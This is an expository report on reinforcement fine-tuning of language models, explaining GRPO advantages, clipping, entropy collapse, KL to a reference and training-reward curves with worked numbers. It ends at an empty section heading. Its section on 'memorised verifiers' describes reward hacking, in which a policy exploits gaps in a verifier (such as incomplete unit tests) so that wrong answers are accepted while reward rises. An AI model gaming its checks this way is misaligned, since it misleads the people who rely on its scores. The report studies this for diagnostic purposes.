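# Entropy collapse, KL explosion and memorised verifiers in the reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

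## What happens in reinforcement fine-tuning, and which numbers are watched?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which the model trains on its own answers. The model attempts a problem several times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the better-scored attempts more probable. Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, instead raises the probability of each word in supplied solutions.

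When a program checks the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the errors such checks make, traces the term to the training recipe for the Tülu 3 model and credits another model, DeepSeek-R1, with making the approach popular. An earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a second neural network trained on people's preferences. A program is cheaper to run, needs no annotators, and has had a reputation for being hard to fool.

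Reinforcement fine-tuning can go wrong in three ways. The model's output can become nearly deterministic, the model can drift without limit from its starting point, and it can learn what the verifier accepts instead of how to do the task. Engineers look for these failures in a few curves, and understanding the curves requires knowing the training loop that produces them.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, computed token by token (a token is a word or part of one). In each round of training, the policy samples a group of responses, called rollouts, for each prompt in a batch. The rollouts differ because sampling is random. A verifier gives each rollout a reward, commonly 1 if it accepts the response and 0 otherwise. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in its group and adjusts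 the policy's parameters so that the tokens of above-average rollouts become more likely and those of below-average rollouts less likely. The updated policy then samples responses for the next batch. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 8 responses to each of 512 prompts per round, for a total of 4,096 rollouts.

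A typical verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For programming, a typical verifier runs the code against unit tests, which check that given inputs produce the right outputs. Some verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. Verifiers can accept flawed responses, because an answer checker ignores the reasoning before the final answer and a test suite covers only the inputs somebody wrote down. A checker that compares strings may also reject a correct answer, such as "0.5" when the key has "1/2".

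### From rewards to advantages

The comparison within a group is the central step of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and takes the average reward of the group as its baseline. For $G$ rollouts of one prompt with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

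$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and, when only the finished response earns a reward, every token in the rollout receives this same number.

If six of eight rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.75. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 for each correct rollout and 0.5625 for each wrong one. They average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. This standard deviation divides by the group size, as in *MedLoc-R1* (2026); code that divides by seven instead gives +0.54 and −1.62. The rarer outcome always gets the larger absolute value. If only one of the eight rollouts were correct, it would get +2.65 and each of the seven failures would get −0.38.

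If all eight rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. The same happens if all eight fail. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) All-correct groups are common in a run that is going well. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source training system, reports that the share of prompts with such groups kept growing during training, so fewer prompts in each batch carried any signal. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, draws extra prompts and discards those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. These prompts are worth discarding because they shrink the batch gradient and make it more sensitive to noise (*Learning from Hard Prompts*, 2026).

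The formula uses only rewards, so if two of the six accepted rollouts above were wrong, they would still get +0.58 like the other four, and the update would make them more likely. Gupta and Joshi note more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### Importance ratio and clipping

Generating thousands of long responses takes time, so many systems make several updates from each batch; Yu and colleagues made sixteen. After the first update, the current policy differs slightly from the policy that generated the responses. The importance ratio measures this difference as a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The algorithm multiplies the token's advantage by this ratio.

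Clipping keeps the algorithm from updating too far on old samples. It applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and the usual setting of 0.2 allows a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The algorithm ignores the gradient of a token with a positive advantage once its ratio passes 1.2, and that of a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8. A token whose ratio has moved in the wrong direction keeps its gradient, so the update can still correct it. Because the limit is a ratio, its effect depends on the token's starting probability. A token that starts at 0.01 has a ceiling of 0.012, while one that starts at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping does not limit its increase.

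Some runs hardly need clipping. *DeepSeekMath*, for example, reports a single policy update per batch, and every ratio is still 1 at that point. Clipping also doesn't limit how far a policy moves over a whole run, because each new batch resets the comparison. A token whose probability starts at 0.01 and grows by 20 percent per round passes 0.5 after 22 rounds. Measuring this drift requires a fixed point of comparison, which one of the four curves provides.

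### Policy entropy

The first curve measures how undecided the policy is about its next token. If the candidate tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy of that choice is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.80 nats. Three equally likely tokens would give 1.10, the maximum for three. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11, and a certain choice gives zero.

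Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compute entropy at each position as a sum over the model's full vocabulary, then average it over the positions of a response. Cui and colleagues also average over prompts, using batches drawn at random from the training set, so their curve describes the policy on the problems used to train it. The average can be low even before reinforcement learning, because much of any text is highly predictable (the rest of a long word, the closing bracket of a formula). If nine tokens in ten were certain and the tenth had an entropy of 0.80, the average would be 0.08. The mathematics model that Jin and colleagues trained started with an average entropy of 0.3657 on responses to 1,000 of its training prompts. Entropy collapse is a fall of this curve to near zero during training. Entropy does not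 measure correctness, since a policy can be certain of a wrong answer.

### KL to the reference

The second curve compares the policy with a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning began. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL for short:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

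The KL divergence is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference, taken over responses $y$ sampled from the policy for a prompt $x$. If the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reference gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the divergence at that position is 0.18 nats. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Swapping the policy and the reference generally changes the result, so KL is not a true distance, though people often call it one.

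Two runs may log KL on different scales. The sample code in Lambert's lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* sums the log-probability differences over a whole response, while the KL term in GRPO's objective averages over tokens. A mean gap of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. The logged value is also estimated from samples, so it depends on the choice of estimator.

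KL can be measured without being penalised. GRPO as first published subtracts the KL divergence, weighted by β, from the objective, and *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. This penalty may still pull the policy back towards the reference when every advantage in a group is zero. Yu and colleagues removed it, arguing that a model learning to produce long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, and Cui and colleagues set it to zero by default. Lambert reports that many reasoning recipes now omit the penalty, but that practitioners still watch KL because a very large value usually indicates a bug or a broken model. What counts as too large is a matter of degree. He shows a run of a 7-billion-parameter model with no penalty in which reward climbs over roughly a million rollouts while KL rises and then wanders, and he calls this shape healthy.

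### Training reward and holdout accuracy

Training reward is the mean reward over the rollouts in the current batch. With rewards of 0 and 1, it is the share of responses the verifier accepted, on prompts the policy may have seen many times before, and its maximum is 1. Reward saturation is the point at which the curve nears its maximum and stops rising. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, mark that point at the first step where reward reaches 99 percent of the highest value in the run. The curve does not show whether the accepted responses were right. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that the true reward for an individual rollout is normally unavailable, and so builds a setting in which an exact verifier can score every rollout alongside the flawed one used for training.

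Holdout accuracy is the share of problems kept out of training that the policy answers correctly. Engineers pause training at intervals to measure it, without updating the policy on the results. Sampling one answer per problem gives a noisy curve, especially on a small benchmark. AIME 2024, which many of these papers use, has only 30 competition problems, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points. Rahman and colleagues therefore average over 16 samples per problem, and Yu and colleagues over 32. This average differs from pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct, which cannot fall as k grows.

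Training reward can keep rising while reward on held-out problems falls. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports such a run on program verification, which ended with a training reward of 0.752 and a held-out reward of 0.539. Both figures are averages that include partial credit for programs that build but do not verify, so neither is an accuracy. The held-out figure also uses only one sample per problem, compared with eight in training. Yu and colleagues found that final training reward often bore little relation to validation accuracy across their experiments, which they attributed to overfitting. If the same verifier grades both the training and held-out problems, a gap in its checks can inflate both rewards.

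### What "memorised verifier" means

This report uses "memorised verifier", which is not a standard term, for two conditions in which the policy has learned what the check accepts rather than the task the check is meant to test.

A stored answer is a correct final answer that the policy recalls for a prompt it has seen before, rather than reaching it by reasoning. For example, a policy trained often enough on the sum 4,817 + 2,366 can produce 7,183 whatever it writes beforehand, and then fail on 4,818 + 2,366. The policy may also have memorised the answer before reinforcement learning began. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model Qwen2.5-7B only the opening of a benchmark problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question word for word, wrote out a solution and gave the right answer, 7. The opening does not contain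 enough information to determine the answer, so the model must have remembered at least the question. We cannot tell from a single response whether it also remembered the answer or worked it out.

A verifier is exploited when the policy uses its gaps to get wrong responses accepted. Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years, and the verifier tests it on 2020, 2023 and 2024. Code that checks only whether the year divides by four passes all three tests but fails on 1900. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls such responses accepted errors, or hacks. A response counts if it is wrong and the verifier accepts it, whether or not there was any intent to cheat. An audit, meaning an independent check of whether an accepted response is correct, will catch the leap-year function but not the stored answer 7,183, because that answer is right.

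Moya and colleagues split the acceptance rate into a correct part and a hacked part. Reward can rise even when the model is failing to learn the intended task. For example, if acceptance climbs from 60 to 80 percent while the hacked share of accepted responses grows from 10 to 40 percent, the rate of correct responses falls from 54 to 48 percent.

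## Why does the policy become nearly deterministic?

Policy entropy usually falls during reinforcement fine-tuning because rewarded responses tend to be ones the policy was already likely to produce. Raising the probability of a likely token concentrates the next-token distribution. Updates that raise the probability of rare tokens spread it out, but they have less total effect over a run.

### Entropy in eleven training runs

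Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models (pretrained models with no further training) on mathematics and programming problems. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek families. The training objective had no entropy bonus or KL penalty to keep entropy up. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on validation problems climbed quickly and then levelled off.

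Averaged over the 11 models, 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800 the figures were 94 and 93 percent, so entropy and accuracy changed very little in the last two-thirds of training. Cui and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from entropy. They caution that other groups have seen different entropy patterns with different models or with responses sampled from other policies.

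Entropy also falls in tasks other than mathematics and code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from post-training, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, by which point it had stopped exploring.

### How an update changes entropy

A language model computes a score, or logit, $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

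$$\pi_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_v$. Since $\ln \pi_v = z_v - \ln\sum_u e^{z_u}$, the log-probability of a token changes by its own logit change minus the average logit change, weighted by the probabilities:

$$\Delta \ln \pi_v \approx \Delta z_v - \sum_u \pi_u \Delta z_u$$

Raising every logit by the same amount therefore has no effect.

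Entropy is $H = -\sum_v \pi_v \ln \pi_v$, and a small change in the probabilities alters it by

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \Delta\pi_v \ln \pi_v - \sum_v \pi_v\, \Delta \ln \pi_v$$

The second sum is the total change in probability, which is zero because the probabilities still add up to 1. In the first sum, $\Delta\pi_v \approx \pi_v\,\Delta\ln\pi_v$. Substituting the expression for $\Delta\ln\pi_v$ gives

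$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_v \pi_v \ln\pi_v\Big(\Delta z_v - \sum_u \pi_u \Delta z_u\Big) = -\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi_v,\ \Delta z_v\big)$$

When the more likely tokens get the larger logit increases, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues adapted this part of the argument from an article by Jiacai Liu.

What remains is the logit change that policy gradient produces. Policy gradient is the basic method behind GRPO: it moves the parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. With learning rate $\eta$ and advantages $A_a$, the change in one logit is

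$$\Delta z_v = \eta \sum_a \pi_a\big(\mathbf{1}[a=v]-\pi_v\big)A_a = \eta\,\pi_v\Big(A_v - \sum_a \pi_a A_a\Big) = \eta\,\pi_v A_v$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=v]$ is 1 if $a$ and $v$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. The last step holds because advantages average to zero under the policy. The factor $\pi_v$ appears because the policy samples likely tokens more often, so they receive more updates. The entropy change is then

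$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\ln \pi_v,\ \pi_v A_v\big)$$

The proof assumes a tabular policy, in which each pair of context and next token has its own adjustable logit. A real network computes all its logits from shared weights, so an update on one prompt also shifts probabilities on others. The derivation also assumes that the policy keeps reaching the same contexts, although changing the policy changes the openings it generates and therefore the contexts that follow. It ignores clipping and the optimiser's rescaling of gradients, and it is accurate only for small steps.

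Cui and colleagues compared the formula with a training run of Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO without clipping. They treated each whole response as a single choice, divided its log-probability by its length, and computed the covariance within each group of rollouts. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve had much the same shape as the curve of entropy lost per step, large at first and smaller later. This match supports the formula's account of the direction and timing of the collapse, but it doesn't test the predicted size in nats, because dividing by length changes the scale.

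### A worked example

A policy that gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.80 nats. If the first token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the expected reward is 0.7. Subtracting this from each reward gives advantages of 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. (GRPO would also divide these by the standard deviation of the rewards, which this example omits.) With a learning rate of 1, multiplying each advantage by its token's probability gives logit changes of 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07.

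The average log-probability is −0.802, the average logit change is 0.112, and the average of their product is 0.009. The covariance is therefore 0.009 − (−0.802 × 0.112) = 0.099, so the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.099 nats. Applying the softmax to the new logits gives probabilities of 0.764, 0.154 and 0.082, with an entropy of 0.70 nats. The exact fall is 0.102 nats.

| Rewarded token | Advantages | Logit changes | Predicted entropy change | Exact change | New entropy |
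|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.7) | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | 0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | −0.099 | −0.102 | 0.70 |
| Second (0.2) | −0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | −0.14, 0.16, −0.02 | +0.066 | +0.062 | 0.86 |
| Third (0.1) | −0.1, −0.1, 0.9 | −0.07, −0.02, 0.09 | +0.032 | +0.032 | 0.83 |

Rewarding the third token raises entropy, but only by a third as much as rewarding the first token lowers it. The policy seldom samples the third token, so its logit moves slowly. GRPO narrows this gap by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges the advantages when success is rare. The predicted change in entropy is then −0.215 for rewarding the first token and +0.107 for rewarding the third. The rise is also temporary, because if the third token remained the only correct one, it would eventually become the likely token, and further reward would lower entropy again.

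The same arithmetic shows why collapse slows down and is hard to undo. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, rewarding the first token lowers entropy by only 0.003, and rewarding the third raises it by 0.001, compared with 0.032 before.

### Why the covariance stays positive

Entropy falls as long as the policy's preferred choices are also the ones that earn reward, as they usually are in a competent model. Cui and colleagues sorted prompts by how often the policy solved them and found that the covariance between probability and reward was larger on easier prompts. On hard prompts, a response's probability is a poor guide to whether it is correct, so rewarding correct responses sharpens the distribution less.

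A few tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues scored each token in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplying the two differences. The mean score was 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02 percent.

Token-level analyses published in 2026 break the change down further, into the effect of each sampled token. If the policy samples token $a$ and the rollout has advantage $A$, the update adds $\eta A(1-\pi_a)$ to that token's logit and subtracts $\eta A\pi_v$ from the logit of every other token $v$. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, write the resulting entropy change as $-\eta A\,\Phi_a$, with

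$$\Phi_a = \pi_a(\ln\pi_a + H) - \sum_v \pi_v^2(\ln \pi_v + H)$$

For the three tokens in the example, $\Phi$ is 0.141, −0.332 and −0.321. A positive value means that reinforcing the token lowers entropy and suppressing it raises entropy. A negative value means the reverse.

Reinforcing a token can raise entropy even when the token is already fairly likely. In *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the first term of $\Phi$ changes sign at a probability of $e^{-H}$, which is 0.45 here. The second term pushes towards higher entropy when the update reinforces a token, so the threshold below which reinforcement raises entropy moves up to about 0.60.

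A steady fall in entropy needs a link between reward and token probability, because sampling likely tokens more often than rare ones is not enough to cause it. Luo and colleagues prove that the average of $\Phi$ over tokens sampled from the policy is exactly zero. In the example, 0.7 × 0.141 is 0.099, which cancels 0.2 × 0.332 plus 0.1 × 0.321, because the decreases are frequent but small and the increases are rare but large. If reward had nothing to do with which token the policy chose, the expected effects on entropy would therefore cancel to first order.

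The cancellation is less exact for large steps. With a learning rate of 1 and an advantage of 1 for whichever token is sampled, the exact entropy changes in the example are −0.147, +0.144 and +0.252 nats, and their weighted average is −0.049. Random sampling alone can therefore reduce entropy slightly, though this effect shrinks roughly with the square of the learning rate.

Luo and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. As the distribution narrows, rare tokens appear in fewer rollouts, so the updates that would widen it become scarcer. In their analysis, the opposing effects on the distribution nearly cancel at each step, so mild changes to token weights can reverse the net effect.

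Some of the lost entropy is part of learning. Zhang and colleagues call the signed quantity $-A\,\Phi_a$ entropy polarity, and found that it closely tracked the entropy changes they measured during training. When they trained models only on tokens whose updates raise entropy, the models kept their entropy but earned less reward. Training only on the entropy-lowering tokens improved reward early, but entropy fell quickly and exploration suffered. The strongly entropy-raising tokens included many connectives, such as "and" and "that", which leave a sentence open to several continuations. The strongly entropy-lowering ones included "find", "product" and "final", which belong to more constrained steps of a solution.

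### The role of positive advantages

Jin and colleagues attribute entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. A positive advantage raises the probability of the sampled token, which was usually likely already, and lowers the probability of all the others. When the advantage is negative, the update instead moves probability from the sampled token to the alternatives.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in one run only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and in another only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. From a starting value of 0.366, entropy fell to 0.015 in the first run and rose to 0.884 in the second. Ordinary GRPO with the same four updates per batch ended at 0.018. Positive advantages alone were therefore enough to collapse the policy.

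In the three-token example, by contrast, most of the fall in entropy comes from negative advantages. When only the first token is correct, its positive advantage contributes 0.030 of the predicted fall of 0.099. The other 0.069 comes from negative advantages, which make two rare tokens even less likely. Real rollouts differ because all the tokens in a response share one advantage. A wrong response may go wrong at a single unlikely step, but most of its tokens were likely in context, and making those less likely raises entropy. The result in Jin and colleagues' experiment therefore depends on how GRPO assigns credit across a response.

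### Why symmetric clipping holds back rare tokens

The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 for the probability ratio allows a much smaller absolute increase in probability for rare tokens than for likely ones. Making rare tokens more likely restores entropy, so the upper limit blocks much of what would counteract the collapse.

The lower clipping bound, by contrast, protects entropy by stopping the algorithm from pushing a rare token with a negative advantage down too far within one batch. Consistent with this, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* that tokens clipped at the upper bound would mostly have raised entropy, while those clipped at the lower bound would mostly have reduced it. Cui and colleagues likewise report a slightly negative average covariance, about −0.03, for the tokens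 that are no longer clipped when the upper bound is raised.

Jin and colleagues varied the two clipping bounds separately. With the symmetric range, entropy fell from 0.366 to 0.018. Raising the ceiling to 1.28 increased the final entropy to 0.539. Lowering the floor to 0.72 reduced it to 0.016, and raising the floor to 0.88 increased it to 0.047. With no clipping at all, entropy ended at 0.067, so clipping deepened the collapse, but most of the fall happened without it. Removing both bounds preserved far less entropy than raising the ceiling alone, probably because the floor no longer protected rare tokens.

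Clipping cannot be the root cause, because entropy also collapses when clipping has no effect. Xu and colleagues trained the same model with a single update per batch, so that every importance ratio was 1. Entropy started near 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and approached zero, much as it did with eight updates per batch. Luo and colleagues similarly note that raising the upper clipping limit does little when the ratios stay close to 1.

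Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch ended with an entropy of 0.118, which is low but well above zero. The two groups used the same model and training problems, so the difference must come from other settings. Xu and colleagues used much smaller batches and, for training with one update per batch, a learning rate of 2.83 × 10⁻⁶, compared with Jin and colleagues' peak of 1 × 10⁻⁶. Either the smaller batches or the higher learning rate could speed up the loss of entropy, but neither group tested this comparison.

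Xu and colleagues describe collapse as an imbalance of entropy flow, in which the tokens that lower entropy outweigh those that raise it in each update. They found the net flow strongly negative in the first 50 steps and close to zero afterwards. Their estimate of the entropy change is more reliable for direction than for size. In the three-token example, it gives −0.17 for rewarding the first token and +0.10 for rewarding the third. Both signs are correct, but both changes are too large.

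### Fewer and more similar problems

The training set also matters. Jin and colleagues cut the full set of about 17,000 mathematics problems down to five smaller sizes in two ways. They either sampled problems at random or grouped similar problems into 1,000 clusters and kept only the largest clusters. The second method should leave a less varied set of the same size. All these runs used one update per batch. The table gives the smoothed entropy at the last step, which was 0.118 on the full set.

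| Number of problems | Largest clusters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10,001 | 0.114 | 0.118 |
| 5,031 | 0.107 | 0.100 |
| 2,538 | 0.087 | 0.104 |
| 1,246 | 0.086 | 0.090 |
| 616 | 0.024 | 0.029 |

Entropy changed little until the set became very small, then dropped by about 70 percent as the set shrank from 1,246 to 616 problems. Jin and colleagues attribute the trend to falling diversity. Comparing the columns tests this claim more cleanly because it holds the number of problems fixed. The clustered sets ended with lower entropy in four of five cases, but the differences are small compared with the effect of set size.

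Shrinking the training set also increases repetition. Over the same number of training steps, a problem in the set of 616 comes up about 28 times as often as one in the full set. Repetition could lower entropy through the covariance mechanism, because problems become easy for the policy with practice, and easy problems have larger covariance. Once the policy solves a problem every time, that problem produces no more updates, but by then the policy's responses to it may already be nearly fixed. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of repetition from that of reduced variety, and it covers only one model.

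Low entropy did not always go with low accuracy in these runs. The model trained on 616 clustered problems averaged 45.1 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1 percent for the model trained on the full set and 41.2 percent for the one trained on 616 random problems. Both models trained on the smaller sets did worse on pass@64, scoring 69.6 and 71.8 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for the model trained on the full set.

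### Collapse that begins before reinforcement learning

Many training recipes put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and the policy may lose much of its entropy during the supervised stage. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that supervised training minimises cross-entropy against a target that puts all the probability on the expert's next token. The gradient on the logits has the same form as a reinforcement learning update with an advantage of +1, except that the token comes from the data rather than from the policy. No negative advantages offset these updates, and the loss on a single repeated example reaches its minimum only when the policy is certain of the next token. Several passes over the same solutions therefore narrow the distribution.

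In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two programming models for 1.0 to 5.8 epochs (passes over the data), then trained each version with GRPO. Average entropy before reinforcement learning was 0.227 nats after one epoch and 0.120 after 5.8. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, longer supervised training lowered the best pass@10 after GRPO from 0.806 to 0.481. Versions that scored higher on single attempts before GRPO tended to score lower after it.

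Their explanation involves the reward signal as well as entropy. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and samples $g$ rollouts, the expected variance of the rewards within the group is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

With eight rollouts, the expected variance of rewards within a group is 0.219 at a success rate of 50 percent and 0.017 at 2 percent. A narrow policy tends to give the same answer every time, so its success rate on a given problem moves towards 0 or 1, and more groups have identical rewards and zero advantages. Aphale and Liu put the danger threshold for groups of eight at a success rate of 8.3 percent, where all eight rollouts fail half the time. Below it, most groups contain no success to learn from, even on problems the policy might have learned to solve.

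The second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, stayed at least 4.2 times above that threshold and showed no such reversal. GRPO improved every version of it. This contrast fits the threshold account, but two models are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in more than their success rates. The formula also depends on $p$, not entropy, so a low-entropy policy that is still right about half the time on a problem would keep its signal there.

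*E3-TIR* (2026), a study of models that use tools while reasoning, reports a related pattern in models that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. These models started reinforcement learning strongly, then stagnated as their entropy fell sharply. Late in training, their rollouts formed markedly fewer clusters of similar content than those of models trained by reinforcement learning alone at the same step. An entropy curve that begins at the first reinforcement learning step does not show any narrowing that happened earlier.

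## What does an entropy curve reveal about a run?

An entropy curve shows how far the policy's next-token choices have narrowed on a particular set of prompts. Entropy can fall because the policy has stopped making mistakes or because it has lost useful ways of solving problems, and the curve alone doesn't distinguish the two. The values also depend on how engineers measure them, so two teams can report different entropies for the same policy.

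### How measurement affects the curve

Computing the exact entropy at a position requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. An estimate that takes less computation averages the negative log-probabilities of only the tokens the policy sampled. For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a single sample gives 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30 nats, and the expected value is the exact entropy, 0.80 nats. Averaging over a large batch removes most of the noise, but the estimate remains biased if the responses came from an older version of the policy or from a sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens.

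The reported entropy also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose one response has 100 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.5 nats and another has 900 tokens with a mean of 0.1. Averaging the two means gives 0.30 nats, while averaging over all 1,000 tokens gives 0.14. Cui and colleagues average within each response first, which gives short responses as much weight as long ones.

Sampling temperature divides every logit before the softmax, and values below 1 sharpen the distribution. At a temperature of 0.6, the three tokens above have probabilities of 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.48. Temperature also affects which openings the policy generates, and entropy is measured on those openings. Jin and colleagues sampled their training responses at a temperature of 1.0, whereas Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled at 0.6, so the two papers'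 entropy values are not directly comparable.

Entropy can change along with response length. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) compares two reward schemes on the task of finding a longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. When only the answer was rewarded, responses soon became short and entropy dropped sharply. Adding a reward for format kept responses about as long as the base model's and entropy higher, though the two policies reached similar accuracy. The higher entropy reflected a different style of writing. Nearly all responses in the second run contained Python code, compared with 35.1 percent for the base model, but the policy did not work through the code to find the answer.

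Finally, a curve computed on the current training batch can move because the prompts have changed, for example when a batch contains harder problems. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) avoided this in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* by measuring entropy on the same 200 prompts before training and at four later points. Entropy on training prompts may also overstate how much the policy has narrowed on other prompts. Jin and colleagues found that the model's entropy on the text of the prompts themselves fell further for competition mathematics, the kind of problem used in training, than for instruction-following prompts.

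### What an average hides

If 95 tokens in a 100-token response have an entropy of 0.01 nats and the other 5 have an entropy of 1.5, the average is about 0.085. At each of those 5 positions, the policy has the equivalent of about 4.5 equally likely options, which could lead to different solutions. A response with an entropy of 0.085 at every position has the same average, but the policy has no real choice anywhere. With two candidate tokens, for example, it picks the more likely one about 98 percent of the time.

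*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) tracks the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy while training Qwen3-14B. At the end of training, more than 86 percent of the positions in this group had also been in the base model's top 20 percent. Training mainly changed the entropy of these tokens and barely changed the rest. A histogram of token entropies, or a separate curve for the top 20 percent, would therefore show changes that the average over all tokens dilutes.

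The average also mixes correct and incorrect responses. If a policy succeeds with probability $p_+$ and fails with probability $p_-$, its average token entropy on a prompt is

$$H_{\text{token}} = p_+ H_{\text{success}} + p_- H_{\text{failure}}$$

Average entropy can fall because more responses succeed, even if neither successful nor failed responses become less varied. If successful responses average 0.10 nats and failed ones 0.20, raising the success rate from 50 to 80 percent lowers the overall average from 0.15 to 0.12. Yu, Li and Wu found higher entropy in failed responses for all 12 policies they examined. The difference persisted when they compared successes and failures on the same questions, although for two policies it was small enough to be due to chance.

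Some of the entropy lost early in a run seems to be of little use. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that entropy fell mainly in incorrect responses, and fastest while accuracy was still rising. The largest reductions were in tokens unrelated to the task, while tokens important to the reasoning became more frequent. This result is compatible with Jin and colleagues' finding that updates with positive advantages cause most of the fall, because it concerns where entropy fell rather than which updates caused it.

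### The case for entropy as a predictor

Cui and colleagues found that a simple formula links validation accuracy $R$ to policy entropy $H$:

$$R = -a e^{H} + b$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the training data. At zero entropy $e^H$ is 1, so accuracy has a ceiling of $b-a$. With invented values of $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1.0$, accuracy would be 34 percent at an entropy of 0.5, 56 percent at 0.1 and 60 percent at zero. A policy at 0.1 could then gain only 4 more percentage points, however long training continued.

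The formula fitted more than 200 measurements with only two coefficients. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues also fitted the coefficients to the first 36 training steps and used them to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. For the final step alone, it was 0.5 and 1.9 points. Three training algorithms produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the coefficients don't depend much on how the algorithm computes advantages.

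These forecasts are accurate, but the formula takes entropy as its input, so it predicts how accurate the policy will be at a given entropy, not when the policy will reach that entropy. The fit also doesn't establish that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, and the exponential is close to a straight line at low entropies, so two curves with the same timing would fit well whether or not one caused the other.

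Cui and colleagues limit the formula to runs without an entropy bonus or KL penalty, and they do not claim that it is universal.

### Accuracy without falling entropy

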